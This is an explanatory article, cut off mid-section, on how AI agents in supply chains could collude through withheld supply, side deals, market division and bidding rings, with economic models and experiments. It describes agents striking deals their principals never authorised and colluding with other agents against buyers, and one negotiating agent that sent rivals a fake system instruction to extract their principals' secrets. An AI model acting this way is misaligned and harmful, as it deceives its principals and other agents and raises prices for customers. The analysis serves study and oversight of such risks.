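# Collusion between AI agents in supply chains: withheld supply, side deals and artificial shortages

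## AI agents in supply chains and what counts as collusion

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model (LLM), that takes actions for someone instead of only answering questions. It can send an order, change a price or negotiate a delivery date. Companies have started to give agents these jobs in their supply chains, and software makers are preparing for deals in which both sides use agents. This raises an old question from competition economics in a new setting, which is whether several agents, each told only to make money, could end up holding back goods, splitting a market, striking deals that their owners never approved, or profiting from a shortage they helped to cause.

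In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the word "principal" for the person or firm that deploys an agent. The term comes from the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for you may not do quite what you want. They point out that this can happen with an AI agent because the principal cannot spell out every preference, or because the agent misreads the ones it did spell out. For example, a company that tells its agent to cut purchasing costs has probably not listed every kind of deal it would not want the agent to make.

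### Where agents act in the chain

A factory that makes cordless drills might sell them by the container to a distributor, which stocks them for a whole region. A wholesaler buys pallets from the distributor, and a retailer buys boxes from the wholesaler and sells the drills one at a time. Goods move down the chain while orders and money move up. Each company usually sees little beyond its direct customers' orders, so a factory that receives a huge order cannot easily tell whether more people want drills or a company two stages down is filling a warehouse. Real chains are more complicated because each stage has several competing companies, some of which sell to firms they also compete with.

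Agents already do some of the work in most of the tasks that connect these stages. TechTarget's *7 benefits and use cases of AI in procurement* describes tools that identify qualified suppliers before negotiations start, and agents that make low-risk, high-volume pricing decisions on their own. The use of agents for ordering and pricing is more advanced in groceries and general retail, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Crisp, a data company in Arkansas, works out how much fresh produce a grocer should order each week. Relex Solutions, whose clients include Whole Foods and Sprouts, uses agents to prepare price updates and promotions. Duvo.ai, a European company, estimates what a supplier's product should cost based on commodity, labour and transport costs, then writes back to the supplier to accept or reject its price.

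AI agents may also affect who gets goods and when. Walmart reports that agentic systems help it anticipate demand and keep orders moving. The Japanese electronics company NEC (2026) piloted negotiating software on its group companies' procurement systems to automate changes to parts delivery schedules. These tasks differ from deciding which of five customers gets the last pallet, but not by much.

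### How much authority the agents had by 2026

Walmart's negotiating agent is the best documented. The company has more than 100,000 suppliers, and Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring enough buyers to negotiate would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart therefore gave part of the job to a chatbot from Pactum. Fortune (2021) described how customers set up Pactum's software by specifying what they want on price, delivery, payment dates and quality, which of these they would trade for others, and what limits the software must respect. ASCM, a supply-chain trade association, reports that the chatbot handles 2,000 negotiations at once and, citing Forbes, that it succeeded with 68% of participating suppliers, with average savings of 3%.

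Within those limits, the agent can close deals by itself. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, classify deployments as assisted, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. They count Walmart's as fully autonomous because it settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. The shipping company Maersk uses a semi-autonomous system, which got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom also used semi-autonomous systems, for maintenance and operations contracts.

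These differences are easy to overlook. The MIT Sloan press release *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) groups Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as companies that use agents for supplier deals at scale, and the trade outlet PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds that the resulting terms are binding. Both statements can be true while the software at two of the three companies still needs a human to approve the most important decisions. Even vendors, who have an incentive to promote autonomy, tend to hedge. Duvo.ai's chief executive told Modern Retail, "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous", and his product calls in a person when a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers.

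Companies do seem to give agents more autonomy as they use them. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described the usual path in an interview reported by 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, a human confirms the agent's proposal in every round. As trust grows, customers raise the limit below which the agent may negotiate alone, from thousands of dollars to tens and then hundreds of thousands. Keil sells such agents, so his account is partly a sales pitch, but it fits what Revilla and Saenz found at larger companies.

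Adoption across the whole economy is still low. Zycus, another vendor, surveyed 240 senior procurement leaders and found 82% open to letting agents negotiate purchases and 6% already doing it. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but Zycus has little reason to understate adoption. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 213 procurement executives in March and April 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*). Only 18% of the organisations in that survey had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a human must approve (MH&L News, *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain*). This is more worrying than the adoption figures, because most of these companies have not finished deciding what their agents may do, which makes it hard to say when an agent has done something it shouldn't.

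Walmart's agent bargains with human suppliers, and Duvo.ai's reads suppliers' emails. So far, agents bargain with other agents mostly in experiments. NEC's *Negotiation AI* page presents its software as suited to bargaining between AIs, where the two sides need not share data or agree in advance on how to make concessions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In an experiment outside supply chains, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings. The agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026).

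Collusion could happen before agents routinely negotiate with each other. If three rival wholesalers each run a pricing agent, those agents can watch and react to one another's prices without communicating.

### What counts as collusion

Parties who should act independently collude when they raise their joint gain at the expense of customers, rivals or their own principals. The independence condition excludes ordinary, accepted cooperation, such as that between a factory and its distributor.

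Whether a discussion between agents is suspect depends partly on where their companies stand in the supply chain. Dealings between companies at the same stage, such as two wholesalers, are horizontal, and those between companies at different stages, such as a factory and a distributor, are vertical. If the agents of two rival wholesalers discuss the price of drills, something has probably gone wrong already. But a wholesaler's agent and a distributor's agent have to discuss it, because one is buying from the other. A vertical deal becomes suspect because of its terms. The distributor's agent might offer a discount on condition that the wholesaler stops supplying a particular discount store, or refuse to deliver unless the retailer keeps the shelf price of a drill above $80. Economists call the second arrangement resale price maintenance.

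Collusion is explicit when agents communicate an agreement, as when one writes to another, "I'll stay at $50 if you do", and the other accepts. It can also be tacit, with each agent only reacting to what the others do. For example, each wholesaler's agent finds that whenever it cuts its price, the others cut theirs within the day, so it stops cutting and everyone stays at $50. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but the two kinds of collusion leave different evidence and are treated differently under competition law, which depends largely on whether there was an agreement.

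A seller withholds when it offers less than it could profitably sell at the going price, in order to raise that price. This is profitable only if the higher price on its remaining sales makes up for the sales it gives up. Withholding is one way to create an artificial shortage, in which withholding, hoarding or inflated orders cause a shortage even though there are enough goods or capacity to go round. Buyers can inflate orders without colluding. In shortage gaming, they order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of each order. For example, a retailer that needs 100 drills and expects the distributor to ship only half of every order will ask for 200. If all the retailers do this, the distributor receives orders for twice the real demand, and a modest shortfall looks severe.

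Arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between two places, times or contracts. It is normally harmless and often useful, since it moves goods to where people want them more. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that trading algorithms in financial markets already exploit small price gaps faster than people can react. Arbitrage becomes manipulative when the trader caused the price difference. For example, a distributor's agent can legitimately ship drills north because a storm has emptied the shelves there, but it is manipulating the market if it left its northern warehouse empty so that it could charge a premium for those drills.

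Whether a price is too high is judged against the competitive benchmark, the price or quantity that would result if each seller acted independently in a single round. With only one round, sellers need not fear that rivals will later punish them for cutting prices. The benchmark price is often higher than the cost of production. Suppose a drill costs $30 to make, and two factories that ignored each other's future reactions would both sell it at $40. The $10 margin then exists because buyers have few alternatives. A price of $50 would need explaining, though the cause could still be innocent, such as more expensive batteries or a fire at one factory.

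### Who loses

Collusion most obviously harms final customers, who pay more for the drill or cannot buy one. It also harms excluded rivals. A retailer that cannot get stock loses sales to one that can, and it may go out of business even if shelf prices hardly change.

Collusion can also harm the agents' own principals, which is easy to overlook because the word "cartel" suggests that owners profit. For example, a wholesaler might judge its purchasing agent by the number of contracts it closes, while a distributor judges its sales agent by the average price. The two agents can both score well by closing many contracts at high prices, at the wholesaler's expense. This is a side deal, an agreement between agents that their principals did not authorise or do not know about. Principals have a strong reason to look for collusion that harms them, but may choose not to investigate if they profit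 from it.

A principal probably would not notice a side deal. In Anthropic's office market, agents that ran on the stronger of two models got better results by several measures, and Exame reports that the employees with the weaker agents did not always notice the difference. An agent can also harm its principal without colluding, by falling for a trick. One high-scoring agent in the negotiation competition sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers down to the best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answers. Some opponents gave away their principals' secrets, according to MIT Sloan.

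### Four forms

In the simplest form of collusion, producers jointly restrict output. Suppose two factories make equivalent drills, and an AI agent plans production at each. Both agents cut a shift, and each keeps output low as long as the other does. The price to distributors rises from $40 to $50, and buyers at every later stage of the supply chain pay more.

Agents can also divide products or customers between them. For example, two wholesalers might serve the same 200 shops. If one wholesaler's agent stops quoting to shops in the north and the other's stops quoting to shops in the south, each can charge its remaining shops more without losing them to the other. The agents need never discuss prices. This is hard to judge because companies also specialise for good reasons. A useful test is whether leaving the north would have made sense for the first wholesaler even if the second had kept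 competing in the south.

A third possibility is that one agent controls a rival's supply. Say the distributor also runs its own web shop. The independent retailers who buy drills from it are then both its customers and its competitors, and its agent can deliver late or charge them more whenever they undercut the web shop. A company that does this on its own is engaging in exclusion, not collusion, but it gives the stronger agent something to bargain with. Once the retailer's agent agrees to keep prices up in exchange for on-time deliveries, the two agents are colluding against the people who buy drills.

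Finally, agents may auction scarce stock after helping to make it scarce. For example, some wholesalers' agents might hoard drills for weeks while the distributor's agent holds back a container. When the shelves run empty, the agents auction the last 1,000 drills among themselves, and the winners resell them to shops at a large markup. The problem is the earlier hoarding and withholding. The auction would look acceptable on its own, because bidding could be a reasonable way to share out goods in a real shortage.

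### What "emergent" means

Tomašev and colleagues use "emergent" for whole economies of agents that develop without anyone designing them. Collusion is emergent in a narrower sense, when agents collude without anyone having instructed them to. An agent that fixes prices because its prompt (the written instructions it receives) tells it to is a tool in an ordinary cartel. Some prompts are harder to classify. "Maximise profit" is not an instruction to collude, but "maximise profit and let nothing stop you" is not quite neutral, so the wording of the prompt matters a lot in judging whether an experiment shows emergent collusion.

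Calling collusion "emergent" also leaves open whether the agent understood what it was doing. Suppose three agents, in three different markets, each keep the price of a drill at $50 alongside a rival. The first is a simple learning program that arrived at $50 by trial and error and has no internal representation of a competitor. The second runs on an LLM and wrote in its working notes that it would hold its price for as long as its rival did. The third also runs on an LLM but picked $50 because its training text contains many examples of sensible shopkeepers avoiding price wars. All three cases are emergent, and buyers are equally badly off in each. Even the written notes do not quite prove understanding, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its action.

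A company can instruct its agents not to collude, and this may restrain an agent that can recognise when it is about to do so. The instruction has no effect on the trial-and-error program, which cannot read it.

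## Theory: when holding back supply pays, and for whom

An agent that searches for profit will tend to withhold supply wherever doing so is profitable, whether or not it understands why. Economists have worked out when withholding is profitable, and an example with one small market shows most of their reasoning.

### One supplier cuts its output

Suppose two suppliers, A and B, make identical battery packs for drills. Each pack costs $4 to make, and an AI agent at each supplier decides how many to make each week. The price depends on how many packs reach the market in total:

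P = 30 − 0.1Q

P is the price in dollars and Q is the two suppliers' combined output, so each extra pack lowers the price of every pack by ten cents. This is a Cournot market, in which sellers choose quantities and their combined output determines the price. In a Bertrand market, sellers choose prices instead.

If A and B each make 100 packs a week, the price is $10 and each earns a profit of $6 per pack, or $600 a week. If A's agent then cuts output to 80, the price rises to $12. A loses the $6 profit on each of 20 packs, or $120, but earns $2 more on each of the 80 it still sells, or $160, so its profit rises to $640. B still sells 100 packs, so its profit rises to $800.

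A is withholding supply, since it could have sold those 20 packs at a profit at the old price. But this isn't collusion. A's agent needs nobody's agreement, because 80 packs is A's most profitable output when B makes 100.

A's cut gives A and B a reason to make a deal. B gained $200 from it and A gained only $40, so B would like A to cut further than A would alone. If A cut to 60 packs, the price would be $14, A's profit would fall back to $600 and B's would reach $1,000. B's agent could offer A's agent $100 a week for the extra cut, leaving A with $700 and B with $900. Both would be better off than before, because buyers would pay more. If the agents arrange this without their principals' knowledge, it is a side deal, even though both principals profit.

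### The benchmark and the cartel

Without a deal, B would respond to A's 80 packs by cutting its own output from 100 to 90, its most profitable choice. A would then raise its output to 85, and the adjustments would keep shrinking until each supplier made about 86.7 packs. The price is then $12.67 and each earns $751. Neither can earn more by changing its own output alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the competitive benchmark for the battery market. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), LLM suppliers in a similar simulated market settled near the same kind of equilibrium when they could not see each other's decisions.

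Even this price is more than three times what a pack costs to make, so a large margin is poor evidence of collusion when there are only two sellers.

Together, A and B could do better by making 65 packs each. The price would be $17 and each would earn $845. But each supplier could earn more by breaking the cartel agreement while the other kept to it. If B stays at 65, A's best output is 97.5 packs, which lowers the price to $13.75 and earns A $951.

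| Situation | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | $10.00 | $600 | $600 |
| A cuts alone | 80 | 100 | $12.00 | $640 | $800 |
| One-round equilibrium | 86.7 | 86.7 | $12.67 | $751 | $751 |
| Cartel | 65 | 65 | $17.00 | $845 | $845 |
| A cheats on the cartel | 97.5 | 65 | $13.75 | $951 | $634 |

### How patient the suppliers have to be

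If A and B met only once, both would cheat, but when they meet every week, each can punish the other later for cheating. Suppose each makes 65 packs as long as the other does, and goes back to 86.7 packs for good if the other ever cheats.

Whether this holds depends on how much a supplier cares about later weeks. Economists measure that with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives next week. A supplier that keeps to the cartel earns $845 every week, which is worth 845/(1 − δ) today. A supplier that cheats earns $951 once and $751 in every later week, which is worth 951 + 751δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the cartel is at least as good when

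δ ≥ (951 − 845) / (951 − 751) ≈ 0.53

This threshold is very low. A supplier with a discount factor of 0.53 would accept 53 cents today instead of a dollar next week, which is an interest rate of nearly 90% a week. Any ordinary company is more patient than that. Harsher punishments would lower the threshold further. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) mention a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival.

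The condition shows only that a cartel can last once it exists, not that suppliers will form one. Equally patient suppliers could also sustain 70 or 80 packs each, and making 86.7 packs every week forever is an equilibrium too. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to predict which of these outcomes an industry will reach. Human managers can settle on one by talking to each other, although this is illegal. Experiments are needed to show whether agents can do so by watching each other.

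An AI agent's discount factor is also unclear. A trial-and-error program has one set by its programmer. An LLM agent has no such number, and how much weight it gives to next month depends on its prompt. If the prompt states that the market closes on Friday, nobody can punish the agent for cheating on Friday. Both sides can therefore expect cheating on Friday whatever happens on Thursday, so a threat to punish Thursday's cheating is empty too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so agents that reason this way would never start a cartel.

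### What helps or breaks coordination

Ivaldi and colleagues compare markets against a baseline in which two sellers set prices for the same product. If one cheats by slightly undercutting the other, it wins every customer for one period, and then both sell at cost forever. Collusion is sustainable only if the sellers' discount factor, the weight they give next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.50. Anything that raises this threshold makes collusion harder.

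The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises with the number of sellers, because each seller gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and has more customers to take from its rivals. In the price-setting market with n equal sellers, this threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.90 for ten. The effect is weaker in the battery market, where a supplier that makes more packs cannot take all of its rivals' sales. A third identical supplier there would raise the threshold only from 0.53 to 0.57. Collusion is also harder to sustain when sellers are unequal. In the price-setting market, a seller with 30% of the sales needs a discount factor of 0.70 to resist undercutting a rival with 70%.

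Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined the European Commission's merger cases and found that the Commission saw tacit collusion as rare and mostly confined to two similar firms. This is evidence of what officials believed, based on markets run by people. Software that can track ten rivals as easily as one might make collusion easier in larger groups, although they would still have to split the profits among more firms.

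Easy entry makes a cartel harder to sustain. New sellers will eventually compete the profits away even if nobody cheats, so members have less to lose by cheating. If an entrant has a 50% chance of arriving in each period and sells at cost, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

Collusion is easier to sustain when sellers can respond quickly to a price cut. If the two sellers could change their prices only once every 12 weeks, a cheater would get 12 weeks of extra sales before anyone could respond, and the weekly discount factor would have to be at least 0.94 for collusion to last. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government used bulk buying to make collusion harder for its vaccine suppliers. Each contract was worth more, and the next chance to punish a cheater was further away. Pricing agents make collusion easier, because a rival's agent may match a price cut within minutes.

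Cheating is most tempting when demand is unusually high, because the cheater captures the sales of a busy week but is punished in ordinary ones. If demand swings randomly between 50% above and 50% below average, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Predictable seasons are worse for a cartel, because its members know at the peak that punishment will come in lean months, when they have less to lose.

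In the battery market, a supplier needs spare capacity both to cheat on the cartel and to punish a rival that cheats. Suppose neither supplier can make more than 70 packs. Cheating then earns only $875, but the punishment is also mild, because both suppliers still earn $840 each when producing flat out. The threshold rises to 0.86. However, the cartel then earns each supplier only $5 a week more than ordinary competition, so they have hardly any reason to form one. If only B is short of capacity and can never make more than 65 packs, A can make 97.5 every week and earn $951 a week indefinitely, because B cannot raise its output to punish A.

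All of this assumes that sellers can see cheating when it happens. Suppose instead that A and B see only the market price. When it falls from $17 to $13.75, A cannot tell whether B has cheated or people bought fewer drills that week. If A ignores the fall, B can cheat in future without being punished, but if A punishes every fall, the cartel will often collapse when nobody has cheated.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a way for a cartel to survive this. The firms choose a trigger price, say $14 in the battery market. Whenever the price drops below it, they go back to their one-round outputs for a fixed number of weeks and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more this week but makes a price war more likely, and the firms set the trigger so that the two effects cancel out.

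No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand was the cause, yet they have to start a price war anyway, because the threat deters cheating only if they carry it out every time. Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s roughly match a pattern of one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

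The result implies that repeated price wars don't prove competition is working, as defenders of concentrated industries often claim, because the wars may be part of how a cartel keeps going. But a cartel can withstand only so much noise. In Ivaldi and colleagues' simplified version, demand sometimes vanishes for a period and sellers can't tell this from being undercut. If that happens 20% of the time, even the threat of an endless price war sustains collusion only if the sellers' discount factor is at least about 0.63. Above 50%, no amount of patience is enough.

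Firms would also find it hard to settle on a trigger price and the length of a price war without talking. Green and Porter accepted that firms might do so tacitly but thought it more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

### When a contract pays for the shortage

A supplier may not need a partner if it owns something else that gains value when the price rises. Suppose A also holds a contract that pays it 50 × (P − 10) dollars a week, or $50 for every dollar by which the price of a pack exceeds $10. Companies routinely use such contracts to insure against price changes or to bet on them.

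B is making 100 packs again. Without the contract, A would make 80. With it, each pack A withholds raises the price by ten cents and the contract's payout by $5, so A earns the most by making only 55 packs, which raises the price to $14.50. A's profit on the packs falls from $640 to $577.50, but the contract pays $225 instead of $100, so A's total profit rises from $740 to $802.50.

The $62.50 that A gave up on its goods is a sign of manipulation, because going below 80 packs was worthwhile only with the contract. A trader who buys the same contract because he expects a shortage does not give up any such amount.

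This test can mislead in two ways. First, a broken machine could also hold A to 55 packs and produce the same figures, so an investigator has to know whether A could have made more. Second, a contract can lead A to make more and so lower the price for buyers. If A had instead sold 50 packs in advance at a fixed $10, it would gain from a lower market price, and its best output would be 105 packs. Valued at the market price of $9.50, its profit on the goods would again be $577.50. The contract would again explain the sacrifice, but buyers would pay less.

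With AI agents, the loss and the gain may also appear in different places. One agent might plan A's production while another trades its contracts, and someone reviewing only the production agent would see what looks like a bad decision. The contract could also belong to a different company, whose agent pays A's agent to cut production.

### Deals up and down the chain

So far A and B have sold straight to the market. In practice they would probably sell through distributors and shops, which gives agents other ways to keep the price high.

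Resale price maintenance can protect a cartel between suppliers. Suppose A secretly gives shops a discount, hoping they will pass it on and sell more of its packs. If both suppliers require shops to charge $25 a pack, the shops cannot pass the discount on, so A has little reason to offer it. A shelf price below $25 is also easier to spot than a private discount. The shops benefit because they no longer have to undercut each other. Suppliers may also have an innocent reason to set a minimum price. A shop that lets customers try tools and gives them advice can lose the sale to a cheaper shop that does neither, and a minimum price protects the margin that pays for this service. The arrangement looks more like collusion if rival suppliers adopt it together, or if the product needs no advice, which is probably true of a battery pack.

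A and B can also coordinate through a company that deals with both. A shared distributor sees how many packs each supplier delivers. Its agent could tell B's agent that A will cut to 65 packs if B does, and later confirm that A has done so. A and B could then reach an agreement and check it without ever exchanging a message. If both suppliers instead hire the same vendor's agent to plan production, and that agent maximises its clients' combined profit, it will choose 65 packs each, because $1,690 is more than $1,502. It needs no threats, since it makes both decisions.

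*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models a looser form of collusion, in which companies at different stages of the supply chain harm buyers without any agreement or threat. Affonso simulated a shopping platform, six sellers and an AI agent that buys for consumers. The platform decides how much weight its rankings give to product quality and how much to sellers' bids for a good position. It can also award badges and place decoy products that make another product look better. The sellers decide how much to bid and how far to tune their product descriptions to sway the agent. The agent weighs quality and price but strongly favours products near the top of the list, a bias Affonso based on tests of real LLM shopping agents.

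The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso averaged the results of 100 runs. He measured harm by the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the platform learned, this measure was 27.0% lower than in an honest market. When only the sellers learned, it was 9.6% higher, because the better sellers had larger margins to spend on their descriptions. When both learned together, it was 37.1% lower, compared with the 17.4% fall that comes from adding the two separate effects. The platform had learned to put high bidders at the top, where the shopping agent was most easily swayed.

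The platform gains from selling positions and each seller gains from winning sales, whatever the others do. No one here is tempted to defect, so no one has to punish defection. The patience condition is therefore irrelevant, which is the main difference from the cartel between A and B.

It also makes "collusion" a questionable name. Collusion raises the parties' joint gain, but in Affonso's simulation the sellers' profits fell while the platform gained only modestly. More accurately, the platform and the sellers separately exploited the same weakness. When he replaced the shopping agent with one that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

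Some of the result comes from how he built the model. The shopping agent is a formula, not an LLM. It must buy one of the six products, so the platform never loses a customer by ranking the products badly. Prices are fixed, so we cannot learn from the simulation whether such a market would lead to withheld goods or higher prices. The mechanism is still plausible for wholesale marketplaces that rank suppliers for purchasing agents, but the 37.1% should not be taken as a forecast.

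### Shortages without collusion

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed shortage gaming with a model they called the rationing game. Several retailers order from a manufacturer that doesn't yet know how much it can make. If orders exceed supply, each retailer receives a share proportional to its order. Lee and his co-authors proved that retailers in this game order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

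Suppose two retailers each need 80 battery packs. The distributor is equally likely to have only 100 packs or enough to fill any order. Each missing pack costs a retailer $6 in lost profit, and each leftover pack costs $1 to store.

If both order 80, each gets 50 packs in a shortage. But if one orders 150 while the other orders 80, the first gets 65 and the other gets 35. On average, the larger order saves the first retailer about $46 in lost profit, more than the $35 it adds in storage costs. The second retailer then has a reason to inflate its own order, and they end up ordering 150 each. Neither then gains by ordering more or less, because ordering one more pack would bring in an extra sixth of a pack in a shortage, worth $1, and leave an extra pack to store if there was no shortage, which costs $1.

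The distributor now has orders for 300 packs when the shops need 160. The retailers have gained nothing, because in a shortage each still gets 50 packs, as if both had been honest, and otherwise each has 70 packs too many. Each retailer's expected cost has risen from $90 to $125. If they could collude, they would agree to order 80 packs each. Inflated orders are therefore what you would expect from buyers who are failing to cooperate, and are evidence against collusion between them.

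In this example, the risk of being left with unwanted packs stops orders from growing further. If the shortage were certain, that risk would disappear and each retailer would keep trying to order more than the other. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that there may then be no equilibrium, and a retailer can justify any order above its real need, however large.

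Lee and colleagues point out that retailers also inflate their orders to protect themselves against imaginary shortages, and they recommend that manufacturers share production and stock figures. If retailers react this way, a supplier's agent could set off a rush of orders just by hinting that stock was low.

Uniform allocation removes the incentive to inflate orders. The distributor offers every retailer an equal share, and anything one retailer doesn't want goes to the others. A retailer in the example would get 50 packs whether it ordered 80 or 800. ZLC, a logistics institute in Zaragoza, describes laboratory tests at two Dutch universities in which people ordered their true need 45% of the time under this rule and less than 10% of the time under proportional allocation. Even under uniform allocation, then, people evidently inflate orders out of habit or suspicion as well as calculation.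 *Capacity Choice and Allocation* also proves that no allocation rule can both make retailers order truthfully and maximise their total profits.

Buyers may hoard even when the allocation rule gives them no reason to exaggerate their orders. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examines 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain whose warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them. A store gained nothing by exaggerating its order, since it might have to take everything it ordered. Yet when the warehouse's stock of a product was in the lowest 10% of its usual range, stores were 31% more likely to order that product on a given day. They ordered early because they expected the warehouse to run out. Like bank runs, these runs on the warehouse need no coordination.

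### From posted prices to bidding

A posted price works as long as there is enough stock to meet demand at that price. Suppose A and B have cut their combined output to 130 packs, but their distributor still sells at the old price of $10. Buyers want 200 packs at $10, and they would pay $17 for the 130th. Whoever gets a pack at $10 can therefore resell it for $17, a total profit of $910 on the 130 packs. Buyers will compete for that profit by ordering early, inflating their orders or offering the distributor something extra. An agent that receives several such offers is already running a crude auction, and it may soon ask for bids openly.

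Bidding lets the seller collect the $910, unless the bidders agree not to compete. Say three wholesalers bid for all 130 packs in an open auction with a rising price. Shops will pay $17 a pack, but the wholesalers have different delivery costs, so a pack is worth $16 to the first wholesaler, $15 to the second and $12 to the third. If they compete, the price rises until the second drops out at $15, and the first wins. If the first two form a bidding ring, the second stays silent and the price stops at about $12. The ring saves $3 a pack, or $390, which the two can share.

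An open auction makes this ring easy to hold together. If the second wholesaler breaks its promise and bids, the first can see the bid and raise its own, so the second can win only by paying more than $16 for something worth $15 to it. A ring is harder to hold together in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid. The first wholesaler would bid about $12, and the second could secretly bid $12.10 and win the lot.

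The ring can deal with that when auctions are repeated. Its members take turns winning, so the others notice if one wins out of turn. Green and Porter note that such a rotation might be perfectly enforceable, in which case an observer would never see a price war. They cite makers of high-voltage switchgear, who used a "phases of the moon" system to decide whose turn it was to submit the low bid for a contract. Dividing a market by territory is stable for the same reason, because members quickly notice when another member sells in their area. Publishing the winner of every auction makes the process more transparent, but it also helps a ring check on its members.

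The ring's $390 comes from whoever sold the packs. Shops are no worse off than under honest bidding, because they get the same 130 packs and still pay $17 a pack. But shops do lose if the bidders helped cause the shortage, for instance by paying the suppliers' agents to cut output. The bidders then buy cheaply because of the ring and resell at a price they pushed up themselves.

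## Market experiments in which the agents cannot talk

In theory, patient sellers can keep prices high just by reacting to one another, but the theory doesn't show that they would ever start. Researchers test whether AI agents do by putting them in a simulated market where they see prices and profits but cannot send messages, so any collusion is tacit. The researchers choose the demand formula, so they can calculate the competitive benchmark and compare the agents' prices with it.

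### Power stations that learn to bid

The experiment closest to a supply chain with limited capacity simulates an electricity market. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) models four power stations on a grid with seven connection points. In each round, every station's agent submits asking prices for successive slices of its capacity. A grid operator buys the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a power line, and this sets a price at each connection point. Asking a very high price for the last few slices has much the same effect as withholding them, because the operator buys them only when it has no cheaper way to meet demand.

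The agents are trial-and-error programs, not LLMs. Each learns one number, which sets how steeply its asking price rises above its true cost as it produces more. After each round it receives its own sales and profit and the prices across the grid, but not its rivals' bids. During the 100,000 rounds of training, each agent's choices were scored by a second program, called a critic, that could use information from the whole market. Rival companies would not normally have that information unless they all trained their software with the same vendor.

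Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran 18 versions of the market, varying demand, the differences in cost between stations, and whether the power lines had limits. Prices were modestly above cost when the lines had no limits and much further above it when they did. The stations' capacities explain much of this. Together they can produce 157 megawatts and demand never exceeds 96, so without line limits any three of them could serve everyone. Once a line is full, cheaper power from elsewhere can't get through, and a station may be the only one able to serve the customers near it, which lets it charge more without the other stations' cooperation.

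High prices alone are therefore weak evidence of collusion, so the paper applied three further tests to the three markets that looked most suspicious, all of which had line limits.

The punishment test forces one trained station to bid whatever earns it the most in that round. In the two markets with low demand, other stations responded by cutting their asking prices, which made the deviation less profitable, and later raised them again. In one of these markets, a station hardly cut its price, apparently because the other two could punish the deviator without it. In the market with medium demand, the other stations reacted little, and the deviator kept its gains. This may be because low demand leaves more spare capacity for punishing a deviator, but the study did not test that explanation.

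The best-response check starts from the bids the agents had learned and repeatedly lets each station in turn switch to its most profitable bid. In both low-demand markets, the first stations to switch gained, but as the others followed, profits generally fell below their starting level. The battery suppliers A and B faced the same choice. The medium-demand market did not show this pattern. The early gains are weaker evidence than they seem, since the authors had chosen these markets partly because a station could gain by deviating.

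For the shortsight test, the authors retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profits. If the threat of punishment had been holding prices up, prices should have fallen, but bids did not fall consistently. The punishment did disappear, and the authors count this as support for collusion. I would give it little weight if the agents could not remember a deviation, because they then had no way to punish one.

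The unchanged bids are more informative because they suggest that much of the markup came from the power lines and would have existed without collusion.

The study therefore offers some evidence of tacit collusion in two of the three markets it tested. It does not show that line limits make collusion more likely, because the authors ran none of these tests on a market without such limits. The markups they report also overstate the problem somewhat, because they compare prices with bids at cost rather than with the competitive benchmark.

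### Two firms and two products

In an early study, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had LLM agents choose how much to produce. The team later reran the study with newer models. Two firms can each make two products, one costing it 40 a unit and the other 50. The price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity. The same model runs both firms for 50 rounds but isn't told how many there will be. It sees the last 15 rounds of results and a note it wrote to itself in the previous round.

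Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, it is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one sells everything. The researchers measured harm by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, as a fraction of its level at the competitive benchmark.

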